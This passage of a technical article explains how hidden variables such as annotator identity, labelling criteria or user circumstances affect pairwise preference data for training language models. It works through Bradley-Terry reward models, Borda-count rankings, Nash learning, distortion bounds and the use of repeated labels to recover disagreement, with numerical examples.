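# Preference data that depend on a hidden variable: averaging over it, recovering it, or placing risk on it

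## How a hidden variable enters a preference label

Preference learning methods train a model on comparisons instead of scores. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and that choice becomes a label. Developers of language models collect many such labels because, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), people find it far easier to state a preference than to assign a calibrated score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating the labels as ground truth. People make them under particular instructions, within a culture, and often with little time, and the prompts may be ambiguous.

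Preference datasets omit much of what affects a label. A typical record holds the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not who made the choice, what standard that person applied or what circumstances they had in mind. Two people can therefore give opposite answers to the same comparison without either making a mistake. Any method that trains on their pooled answers handles this disagreement in some way, even if its designers never considered it.

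### From comparisons to a policy

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the form given in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every item i has a latent strength p_i greater than zero, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into a statement about score differences. For a prompt x and responses y and y',

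P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change these probabilities.

A reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Developers fit it by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset, where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. This loss falls as the chosen responses' scores increase relative to those of the rejected ones.

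The next step trains a policy, the distribution π(y | x) from which the language model draws its response. Chasing reward alone would push the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The policy maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

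where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref and β sets the price of moving. The solution is known exactly: π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used shortcut, runs this formula backwards and fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

A single score per response is a strong assumption, and some methods don't make it. Nash learning from human feedback treats alignment as a game between two policies, with the pairwise probabilities as payoffs. A response's expected payoff is its win rate, the probability that an evaluator prefers it to a response drawn from an opponent distribution μ. With μ fixed, the win rate replaces r in the exponent above. Win rates can be computed from any table of pairwise probabilities, including tables that no set of scores can reproduce.

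### The preference oracle

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, describe the source of the labels as a preference oracle, P(y ≻ y' | x, w), which gives the probability that an evaluator prefers y to y' for prompt x when an auxiliary variable has the value w. The probabilities for the two orders of a pair add to one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the same variable hidden context and write it z. They define it as any information that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Whether a variable is hidden therefore depends on the pipeline. For example, the evaluator's identity is no longer hidden if it is recorded and given to the model.

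The distribution of the hidden variable w may change with the prompt x. For example, people who ask about student loans are not a random sample of all users. *MiCRo* (2025) models the labels as a mixture of several Bradley-Terry subpopulations whose weights vary with x. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, reach a similar structure by giving each user their own distribution over tasks.

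Averaging the oracle over w gives the marginal preference,

P(y ≻ y' | x) = E[P(y ≻ y' | x, w)], with w drawn from its distribution given x.

A set of anonymous labels, one from each evaluator, is a sample from this average. More such labels only make the estimate of the average more precise.

Preferences also vary between prompts, which is easy to confuse with variation within a prompt. Suppose evaluators prefer short answers to factual questions and long answers to requests for advice. A reward model r(x, y) can represent this because the prompt x is one of its inputs. It cannot represent within-prompt heterogeneity, where the prompt and both responses stay fixed but the preference changes with w, because r(x, y) gives each response the same value whatever w is. Enlarging the model or adding prompts does not help.

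### What the variable can be

The most obvious candidate for the hidden variable is the evaluator's identity. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets previously released with only aggregated labels. After excluding pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They then read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, formatting in 20% and 32%, aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%, and the level of technical depth in 10% of each. Errors in a response, such as hallucinations, played a part in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude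 that most of the disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator error. They assigned the causes by their own judgment and agreed with each other only moderately (a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6), but the disagreement rates do not depend on those judgments.

The labelling criterion can vary too. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, combines one set of comparisons in which people were told to judge helpfulness with another in which they were told to judge harmlessness. For a request to do something dangerous, the same person could well choose one response when judging helpfulness and the other when judging harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the instruction becomes hidden context once a developer pools the two sets.

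Annotators can also read the same instruction differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. They class this as a measurement failure and separate it from real differences in preference, because the first calls for clearer instructions and the second perhaps for personalisation. Asking the same annotators again would not reveal the problem, since each applies their own reading consistently. Different readings and different preferences both enter the oracle as a change in w, so the mathematics alone cannot settle which remedy is right.

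The hidden variable can be a fact about someone's situation. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot guides high school students through college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers come from richer families and prefer other content. Income is not in the data, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps the majority a little but greatly harms the students who depend on it. Prompts can also leave out what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues found that underspecified prompts accounted for 20% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 22% of those in HelpSteer2. In one example, a user asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described how good a server it was and the other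 displayed a command prompt, and both are reasonable interpretations of the request.

Knowing a missing fact about a person is not enough to know how they want it used. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) adds the user's stored personal details M to the usual reward R(q, y) for a query q and response y, giving R(q, y, M). In its data, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their details and one without. When the personalised answer was written under an ordinary instruction to use the details where relevant, participants chose it 38.7% of the time, chose the impersonal one 41.9% of the time, and called the rest about equal. The input now included part of w, but how much of that information each user wanted to see in the answer was still hidden.

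The last kind is momentary error. In the same study, ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% where the original preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but a rate this far below 100% means that one label from one person is weak evidence even about that person's own preferences.

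Such error can be placed inside w or outside it. Siththaranjan and colleagues put it inside. They model the evaluator's judgement of each response as its true value plus independent Gaussian noise, and the choice is certain once the noise is fixed (exact ties count as one half). Aiyer and Shao leave it outside, so the same user comparing the same two models on the same task gives a fresh random answer each time. Both conventions give the same marginal preference, but the choice between them matters when a method does something with w other than average it. A method that protects against unfavourable values of w will protect dissenting groups under either convention, but if w includes error, part of that protection will go to lapses of attention.

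*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous labels from a single forced-choice comparison cannot distinguish between three explanations for an even split. Every evaluator may be unsure and answer at random, half the population may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or nobody may have a preference and people may pick at random because the form has no option for a tie. All three populations produce the same distribution of labels, so a larger sample does not help. The proof assumes that people with no preference are equally likely to pick either response. If their choices had an unknown bias, we could learn even less from the labels.

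Preference datasets usually contain too little information to tell people apart. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that large datasets are often anonymous or have too few comparisons per labeller. For example, the January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two language models, had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, which Aiyer and Shao calculate is fewer than three votes per user.

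### Why pooled evaluators do not fit one Bradley-Terry model

It would be convenient if hidden variation washed out, so that a population of Bradley-Terry evaluators looked from the outside like one Bradley-Terry evaluator with average tastes. In general it does not. Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply: the odds that y₁ beats y₃ equal the odds that y₁ beats y₂ times the odds that y₂ beats y₃. Put in terms of probabilities, going round a cycle of three responses must give the same product in both directions,

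P(y₁ ≻ y₂) P(y₂ ≻ y₃) P(y₃ ≻ y₁) = P(y₁ ≻ y₃) P(y₃ ≻ y₂) P(y₂ ≻ y₁).

Averaging probabilities does not preserve this identity, because the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two equally common types of user. One type scores three responses 1, 2 and 3, and the other scores them 1, 2 and 4. The left side of the identity is then about 0.0478 and the right side about 0.0491. This difference is enough to prove that the identity can fail, though it would be too small to notice in real data.

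The failure is easier to see when tastes differ more sharply. Suppose everyone scores y₁ at 0 and y₂ at 3, while half the population scores y₃ at 6 and the other half at 0. In the pooled labels, y₂ beats y₁ 95% of the time, and y₃ beats y₂ half the time. A Bradley-Terry model that matches both facts must give y₂ and y₃ the same score, so it predicts that y₃ also beats y₁ 95% of the time, but the true figure is 75%. Pooling can even produce a cycle. If a third of evaluators rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, and their choices follow their rankings, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in the eighteenth century.

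Some mixtures do fit a Bradley-Terry model. Two equal camps with exactly opposite scores average to a probability of one half on every pair, which is Bradley-Terry with all scores equal. Pukdee and colleagues state that a Bradley-Terry model exists if and only if there is a single positive function h such that, for every pair that appears in the data, the ratio of how often y beats y' to how often y' beats y equals h(x, y)/h(x, y'). This condition holds, for example, when a developer builds the dataset by drawing winning responses from a "good" generator and, independently, losing responses from a "bad" one. Human comparisons may not satisfy it. When the condition fails, fitting a reward model returns the Bradley-Terry model closest to the marginal preferences in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the dataset, so the fitted scores depend partly on which comparisons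 were collected.

### A running example

In this example, two types of evaluator judge three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. Type 1 makes up 70% of the population and type 2 the other 30%. The hidden variable w is the evaluator's type. Momentary error is included in the probabilities rather than in w.

| Probability of preferring | Type 1 (70%) | Type 2 (30%) | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
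| A to C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| B to C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The marginal column is the weighted average of the two types. For A against B it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

To get win rates, let the opponent distribution μ be uniform over the three responses and count a response as winning half the time against itself. For type 1,

- A: (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.767
- B: (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.467
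- C: (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.267

and for type 2,

- A: (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.267
- B: (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.733
- C: (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.500

| Win rate | Type 1 (70%) | Type 2 (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.767 | 0.267 |
| B | 0.467 | 0.733 |
| C | 0.267 | 0.500 |

Neither type follows Bradley-Terry. For type 1, the odds of A over B are 9 and the odds of B over C are 4, so under Bradley-Terry the odds of A over C would be 36, a probability of 97%, but the table has 90%. For type 2, the probability of A over C would be 31%, but the table has 20%. This is allowed because the oracle's only requirement is that the two probabilities for a pair add to one. Such numbers are also plausible, because a type is usually itself a group of people, and pooling the members of a group breaks the Bradley-Terry pattern just as pooling groups does.

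Both types rank B above C, but they disagree sharply about whether A is better than B. Using these win rates in the policy formula, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, a policy trained for type 1 alone gives A about 95% of the time. A policy trained for type 2 alone gives B about 90% of the time and A less than 1%.

A developer who has only the pooled labels can decide what the model should answer in three ways. The first is to average over w. Ordinary reward-model training already does this, and it ranks the responses in the order given by a voting rule called the Borda count. The second is to recover w, by collecting more information about evaluators or by finding patterns in their labels, and then model the two types separately. The third is to keep a single policy but place risk on w, by replacing the average across types with a risk measure, a rule that gives extra weight to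 a response's lower win rates.

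## The case for averaging over the hidden variable

A chatbot usually answers a prompt with no record of the hidden variable, so one policy has to serve everyone who might have sent it. Shirali and colleagues accept this because developers often cannot observe a user's type when the model is in use, and even where they can, a shared standard of truth or safety may matter more than fitting each person's taste. A single policy must trade some evaluators' preferences against others', and averaging gives every evaluator equal weight. Any other weighting counts some people for more than others, which Shirali and colleagues think needs a strong justification.

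For a more formal argument, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, base their choice of target on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that individuals' and society's preferences over gambles all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences treat people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then society must rank gambles by the sum of individual utilities. Aouad and colleagues admit that their utilities describe fixed outcomes, not gambles, so the theorem motivates their target but does not strictly establish it.

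Averaging also needs no information about evaluators, requires only one reward model, and uses every label. Anonymous labels are enough to estimate the marginal preference, and Pukdee and colleagues find that this takes the fewest labels when the margins between responses are large and the comparisons link the responses well. Estimating how the least satisfied tenth of evaluators fare is harder, because at best a tenth of the labels are relevant.

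### Averaging labels and averaging utilities

"The average" can mean two different things here. Let u(y, w) be the utility that an evaluator with hidden variable w gets from response y. The average utility is ū(y) = E[u(y, w)], and this is what Harsanyi's theorem concerns. Anonymous labels instead reveal an average of choices. If each evaluator follows Bradley-Terry, the labels give

P(y ≻ y') = E[σ(u(y, w) − u(y', w))],

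while a reward model equal to average utility would predict σ(ū(y) − ū(y')).

The two expressions agree if everyone has the same utilities. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that, in this case, the fitted reward recovers the annotator's preferences up to an additive constant. They warned that the method could have trouble when annotators have diverse viewpoints. The trouble arises because σ flattens at both ends, so raising a response's lead from three points to thirty adds only five percentage points to its share of an evaluator's choices.

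Aouad and colleagues illustrate the gap with two types of user. For 70% of the population, y is better than y' by one point. For the other 30%, y is worse by M points. With M = 3, y is worse by 0.2 points on average (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2), but it gets 52.6% of the labels (0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526), so the reward model scores it higher. y gets at least 51% of the labels however large M is, so the reward model still scores it higher at M = 100, where y is worse by 29.3 points on average.

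They also show that the standard method, training on pooled labels, gives the most influence to people with the weakest preferences. The result assumes that utilities are linear in some features of the responses and that the feature differences between compared responses follow a Gaussian distribution. The fitted reward then points in the direction of a weighted average of individual utilities. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, where p is their probability of choosing the first response. This quantity is 0.25 when someone is undecided and less than 0.05 when they choose the same way 95% of the time.

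### Why training ranks responses by Borda count

A reward model trained on anonymous comparisons averages over their labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that such a model ranks responses by Borda count, their average win rate against the alternatives in the data. The proof requires only the condition for a minimum of the loss.

Take one prompt with n possible responses, and suppose that the developer samples every pair equally often and has unlimited labels. A pair y, y' contributes to the loss

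−P(y ≻ y') log σ(r(y) − r(y')) − P(y' ≻ y) log σ(r(y') − r(y)).

Its derivative with respect to r(y) simplifies to σ(r(y) − r(y')) − P(y ≻ y'), the predicted probability minus the true one. At the minimum these differences add up to zero for each response:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(y')) = Σ P(y ≻ y'), with both sums over all y' other than y.

The fitted model may be wrong about every pair, but it gets each response's total number of wins right. Adding one half to both sides, for y's comparison with itself, makes the right side n times the Borda count of y. The left side becomes G(r(y)), where G(t) = Σ σ(t − r(y')) with the sum over all n responses. G is the same function for every response and always increases with t, so a response has a higher score if and only if it has a higher Borda count. The usual penalty on large scores only adds another increasing term to G, so the conclusion still holds.

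In the running example, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the marginal preferences gives scores of about 1.23 for A, 0.92 for B and 0 for C.

| Probability of preferring | Marginal preference | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.66 | 0.576 |
| A to C | 0.69 | 0.774 |
| B to C | 0.80 | 0.716 |

Each prediction is off by about eight percentage points, but the errors cancel within each response. A's two probabilities add up to 1.35 in both columns. The Borda counts are

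- A: (0.5 + 0.66 + 0.69) / 3 = 0.617
- B: (0.34 + 0.5 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.547
- C: (0.31 + 0.20 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.337

and the scores follow the same order. Averaging the two types' win rates with weights of 70% and 30% gives the same three numbers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe the Borda count as an average percentile, in a model where each evaluator's choice is certain once w is fixed. Each evaluator ranks all the responses, and a response scores the fraction of them that it matches or beats. Its Borda count is the average of these scores across evaluators. Each evaluator contributes a score between 0 and 1, however strongly they feel. This resembles one person, one vote, and is the best argument for averaging labels even where the result departs from average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

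Voters can gain under Borda count by misreporting their preferences, though, for example by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last. Annotators who want to influence a model have the same incentive.

### When the two averages give the same ranking

Each evaluator's utility is the average plus a personal deviation, u(y, w) = ū(y) + ε(y). Theorem 3.2 of Siththaranjan and colleagues states that the reward model ranks responses by average utility if the deviations are independent and identically distributed across responses and if any lead in average utility, however small, changes some votes. Normal and uniform deviations both meet the second condition. The theorem holds because the chance that an evaluator prefers y to y' then depends only on ū(y) − ū(y'), so a response with higher average utility does better against every alternative.

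This covers slips of attention and small differences of taste that affect all responses alike. It does not cover a hidden variable that matters much more for one response than for another, as in the Pell Grant example. Suppose 80% of the students come from richer families and lose one point of utility when an answer devotes space to the grant, while the other 20% gain twenty points. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2 points (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1), yet 80% of the labels favor the answer that leaves it out. With only these two answers to compare, that answer has a Borda count of 0.65, against 0.35 for the one that mentions the grant. The deviations are far from identical, because income greatly changes the value of the answer that mentions the grant and hardly affects the value of the other.

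If the students had given numerical ratings, an ordinary least-squares regression on them would have learned the average utility, which is higher for the answer that mentions the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such a regression learns the average utility whatever the hidden variable is. The loss of information therefore comes from asking for comparisons, not from averaging itself.

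Averaging labels can also err towards compromise. Shirali and colleagues consider three equally common types of user who judge the length of a summary.

| Reward | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but ranks first in the labels. When evaluators compare medium with long, type A picks medium only 5% of the time, but types B and C each pick it 73% of the time, for an average of 50.3%. The comparison with short gives the same figure by symmetry, and short against long is an even split. Medium narrowly wins both of its comparisons because two types mildly prefer it, while only one strongly prefers the alternative. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion" and count it as a drawback. A developer concerned about the least satisfied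 users might disagree, since the medium summary gives everyone a reward of 1, while a short or long one gives two of the three types a reward of 0.

### How the choice of alternatives changes the ranking

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even when, for every pair, most labels favour the response with the higher average utility. The model ranks responses by Borda count, which depends on how each response does against all the others, and therefore on which others the developer put in the dataset.

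When the developer draws alternatives with unequal frequencies μ, each term in the derivation above gets a weight μ(y'), and the Borda count becomes the average win rate against μ. Shirali and colleagues show how little it takes to change the result. Two equally common types have these rewards:

| Reward | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

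Response y₂ has the highest average reward. In the labels, it beats y₁ 50.2% of the time, but y₁ beats y₃ 57.5% of the time and y₂ beats y₃ only 52.0% of the time, so comparisons with y₃ raise the Borda count of y₁ relative to that of y₂. If y₃ makes up a share of 0.02 of the sampled responses and the other two split the rest equally, y₂ has the higher Borda count, but at a share of 0.04, y₁ does. More labels would not change this, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited number. The Borda counts are nearly tied at both shares, so policies trained at the two shares would barely differ. At equal shares, however, y₁ leads by almost two percentage points, even though y₂ still has the higher average reward. The result also depends on the noise in people's choices. With equal shares, halving all the reward differences inside σ gives y₂ the higher Borda count again.

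Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning. Borda count with equal sampling put the third option first, although each group ranked it second or third, and a moderate change in the sampling shares changed the Borda winner. Average reward put "not at all likely" first. A survey answer about one's own next car is a rough proxy for a preference between chatbot responses, but the example shows the effect with real proportions of opinion.

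### Nash learning as averaging without a score

Nash learning from human feedback avoids the single score but keeps the average. In the version that Horwitz and colleagues give, each of the two competing policies also pays β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. The game then has one equilibrium, where both players use the same policy π. If θ lists the policy's logits, one number per response with π(y) proportional to exp(θ(y)), the equilibrium satisfies

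θ = θ_ref + Pπ/β.

θ_ref is the vector of the reference policy's logits, which the model would keep if evaluators had no preferences. P is the table of marginal preferences, with one half on the diagonal. Multiplying P by π weights each column by how often the policy gives that response, so the entry of Pπ for y is y's win rate against the policy's own responses. Dividing by β sets how far a difference in win rates moves the policy. Since π appears on both sides, a solution is a fixed point, meaning a policy that is already the best reply to itself, given the penalty.

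For the running example, take a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1. Against a fixed opponent that gives A, B and C equally often, the win rates are the Borda counts, and the resulting policy gives A 64% of the time, B 32% and C 4%. At the fixed point, the policy gives A 75% of the time, B 18% and C 7%. B's share falls because much of its Borda count came from beating C, which the policy seldom gives. The result no longer depends on how often the developer sampled each pair, as long as there are enough labels to estimate every entry of P.

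Horwitz and colleagues object that this method still doesn't account for disagreement between types. P is an average over w, and multiplying by π is linear, so averaging the types' tables first gives the same answer as averaging their win rates afterwards. A's win rate of 0.617 against the uniform opponent combines 0.767 among type 1 with 0.267 among type 2. The method would treat a response with a win rate of 0.617 among both types in exactly the same way.

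A defender of averaging can accept this and still prefer A. Choosing A over B raises type 1's win rate by 0.30 and lowers type 2's by 0.467. Weighted by each type's share of the population, the gain is 0.21 and the loss is 0.14. Choosing B therefore means giving a person in type 2 more weight than a person in type 1. The two sides disagree about whether that is ever justified, and more data on marginal preferences cannot resolve the disagreement.

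### How much average utility is at stake

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost when labels are averaged. They scale every utility to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that an evaluator prefers y to y' with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(y'))), where k sets how reliably choices follow utilities. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the method's average utility, in the worst case over populations. A method with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half of the best achievable average utility.

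When each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(k) = k / (4σ(k) − 2),

which is 1.08 for k = 1, 2.53 for k = 5 and 5.00 for k = 10. The proof uses a population in which a small minority gets utility 1 from one special response and nothing from the rest, while the majority gets a tiny utility from every response except the special one. Gölz and colleagues balance the two groups so that every pair splits evenly. The labels then contain no trace of which response is special, even though its average utility is D(k) times that of the others. Noisy choices are an advantage here. At k = 1 people make many "mistakes", and how often they make them reveals how much they care. At k = 10 they almost always choose their favourite, so the labels hardly show intensity at all.

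Nash learning achieves this lower limit. At equilibrium, its policy wins at least half the time against any policy that stays equally close to the reference, including the one with the highest average utility. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, straight lines can bound the curve σ from above and below. Together with the win rate, these bounds imply that the Nash policy has at least 1/D(k) of the highest average utility. Borda count has a weaker guarantee. With no penalty for leaving the reference policy, its distortion is at most D(k)², or 6.4 for k = 5, and for large k it is at least about k, which is twice the optimum.

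With a limit on the KL divergence, standard reward-model training can do far worse, with distortion that can grow exponentially in k. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly all comparisons involve a response c that the reference policy almost never gives. The policy must in practice choose between a and b, but their scores mostly reflect how they did against c, and the worse of the two gets the higher score.

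Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace this failure to the mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those the reference policy gives. They prove that when the two distributions match, standard training with clipped rewards has distortion at most proportional to k, which is optimal up to a constant factor. The paper's plain-language summary adds that the loss stays fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is the best theoretical support so far for ordinary averaging, and it gives a practical reason to collect comparisons between responses that the model itself would give. However, the bound concerns average utility across the population, so a small group can do very badly even when distortion is low.

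### Attempts to repair the average

Aouad and colleagues try to estimate average utility from the same anonymous labels by changing the loss. They assume that deviations from average utility are symmetric, meaning that each pattern of deviation is as common as its opposite. Under that assumption, the majority in each pair always favours the response with the higher average utility. Their sign estimator therefore doesn't use the size of each majority. It fits scores to agree with as many individual labels as possible. In practice, they replace the usual logistic loss with a smooth approximation to the number of labels the scores get wrong.

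They tested the estimator on 200 simulated people. Each was a "digital twin", a language model (GPT-4o-mini) prompted with a real person's answers to a long survey. The twins judged 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. With 200,000 training labels, the angle between the estimated and the true average utility fell from 63° under standard training to 41°, and the share of pairs ordered wrongly fell from about 12% to 8%. The estimator also beat a method that sorted users into two, three or five types and trained a reward model for each. It did so even though the simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, which suggests some robustness. But one language model produced all the preferences, and real people may differ in less regular ways.

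Symmetry is hard to satisfy in the cases that matter most, because a small group with a great deal at stake makes the distribution of utilities lopsided. In the example that Aouad and colleagues use against standard training, 70% of users slightly favour a response and 30% are strongly against it. Since 53% or 51% of the labels favour the response, the sign estimator picks it as well. The estimator would also leave out the Pell Grant. It corrects the discount on confident users when they are spread evenly on both sides of a question, but it cannot detect that one side cares more.

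Detecting that takes more than one anonymous choice per person. Two papers keep the goal of averaging and change only the data. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses each labeller's choice and response time to estimate the average difference in utility, based on a model from psychology in which stronger preferences lead to faster decisions. It assumes that all labellers apply the same threshold of evidence before they decide. Aiyer and Shao use only choices but ask each user to repeat comparisons on the same task, and study how many repetitions are needed to rank by average utility.

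A developer can also average within groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole but not any particular part of it. Their algorithm still needs just one comparison per user, but it also uses a list of groups, which may overlap, and each user's membership in them. Given enough labels, it learns a policy that responds to membership and achieves the distortion D(k) in every listed group at once. If a group's members share a favourite response that the policy is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

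Brodkey and colleagues tried this with people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility from held-out ratings. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. So the best single mixture of coffees for that group would have given it 28% more utility than Nash learning's population-wide policy did. The improvement depends on group membership being related to taste. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if it is unrelated, no algorithm can guarantee a group anything better than D(k).

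## The case for recovering the hidden variable

When anonymous labels split evenly between responses A and B, we cannot tell from them whether every evaluator is indifferent or half always choose A and half always choose B. If all are indifferent, A's win rate against B is 0.5 for every value of the hidden variable w, so its lowest win rate is also 0.5. If they are divided, A's lowest win rate is 0.

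The right response to the split also differs between the two populations. Either answer will do if everyone is indifferent, but if the population is divided, the developer might give each half the answer it prefers or ask users what they want. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test based only on anonymous labels is wrong at least half the time for one of the two populations. Those who favour recovering w conclude that developers should find out what produced the labels before deciding how to combine them.

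Knowing w can also remove the need for a compromise between types. In the running example, always answering with A gives an average win rate of 0.617, but only 0.267 among type 2. A developer who can tell the types apart can give A to type 1 and B to type 2. This raises the average to 0.757 and gives each type a win rate of at least 0.733, both well above what any single policy can achieve.

### What anonymous comparisons leave out

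Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn from comparisons a single utility function that ranks responses by average utility for every population (Theorem 3.4). This holds even if the algorithm receives unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses, each with a fresh draw of the hidden variable. The theorem assumes that evaluators choose without noise once the hidden variable is fixed. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of noisy choice, including Bradley-Terry, as long as there are at least two responses and two types of user.

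They also prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate from anonymous labels how much people disagree, meaning how much the reward difference between two responses varies across users. M-estimators are methods that choose parameters by minimising an average loss over the data, as nearly all machine learning does.

These theorems show only that there are some populations for which no method works. A developer can get around them by assuming something about the population, such as the symmetry that the sign estimator requires, or by collecting a different kind of data.

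### Asking the same person twice

Two labels from each evaluator on the same pair are enough to distinguish the two populations above. Evaluators with firm preferences always give the same answer twice, while indifferent evaluators do so half the time.

Let p(w) be the probability that an evaluator with hidden variable w prefers A to B. With one label per evaluator, we can estimate the average, E[p]. If each evaluator answers twice, and the two answers are independent once w is fixed, the probability that both favour A is E[p²]. These two quantities give the variance of p across evaluators, E[p²] − E[p]².

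Saravanan and colleagues express the same fact as a difference between two rates of disagreement. Two different evaluators disagree with probability 2E[p](1 − E[p]), and one evaluator gives two different answers with probability 2E[p(1 − p)]. The gap between these rates is exactly twice the variance of p. In the running example the rates are:

| Comparison | Two evaluators disagree | One evaluator changes their answer | Gap |
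|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 44.9% | 18.0% | 26.9 points |
| A and C | 42.8% | 22.2% | 20.6 points |
| B and C | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0 |

Evaluators often disagree about B and C, but all of that disagreement is momentary error, since both types prefer B to C with probability 0.8. Most of the disagreement about A and B comes from lasting differences between people.

The calculation depends on the two answers being independent. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will seem to have a firm preference, so an indifferent population could look divided. Waiting a few days and hiding the earlier choice should reduce this problem. Asking twice also cannot distinguish people who have no preference from people who apply one erratically. To tell them apart, Saravanan and colleagues recommend letting evaluators decline to choose.

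Another difficulty is that it takes about 400 people to estimate, to within five percentage points, how often people repeat their answer for a single pair of responses. Preference datasets contain thousands of pairs, most with only a few labels, so a practical method has to combine evidence from different prompts.

Shirali and colleagues estimate the variance of p without asking anyone the same question twice. They take pairs of labels that one person gave to different comparisons and train a model to predict the probability that the same person would give both answers. They then apply the model to the same comparison entered twice to estimate the variance. Dividing this estimate by the squared slope of σ at the average reward difference gives an approximate variance of rewards.

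They use this variance to correct DPO. If Δ is a user's reward difference between two responses and Δ̄ is its average across users, then

E[σ(Δ)] ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ''(Δ̄) Var(Δ).

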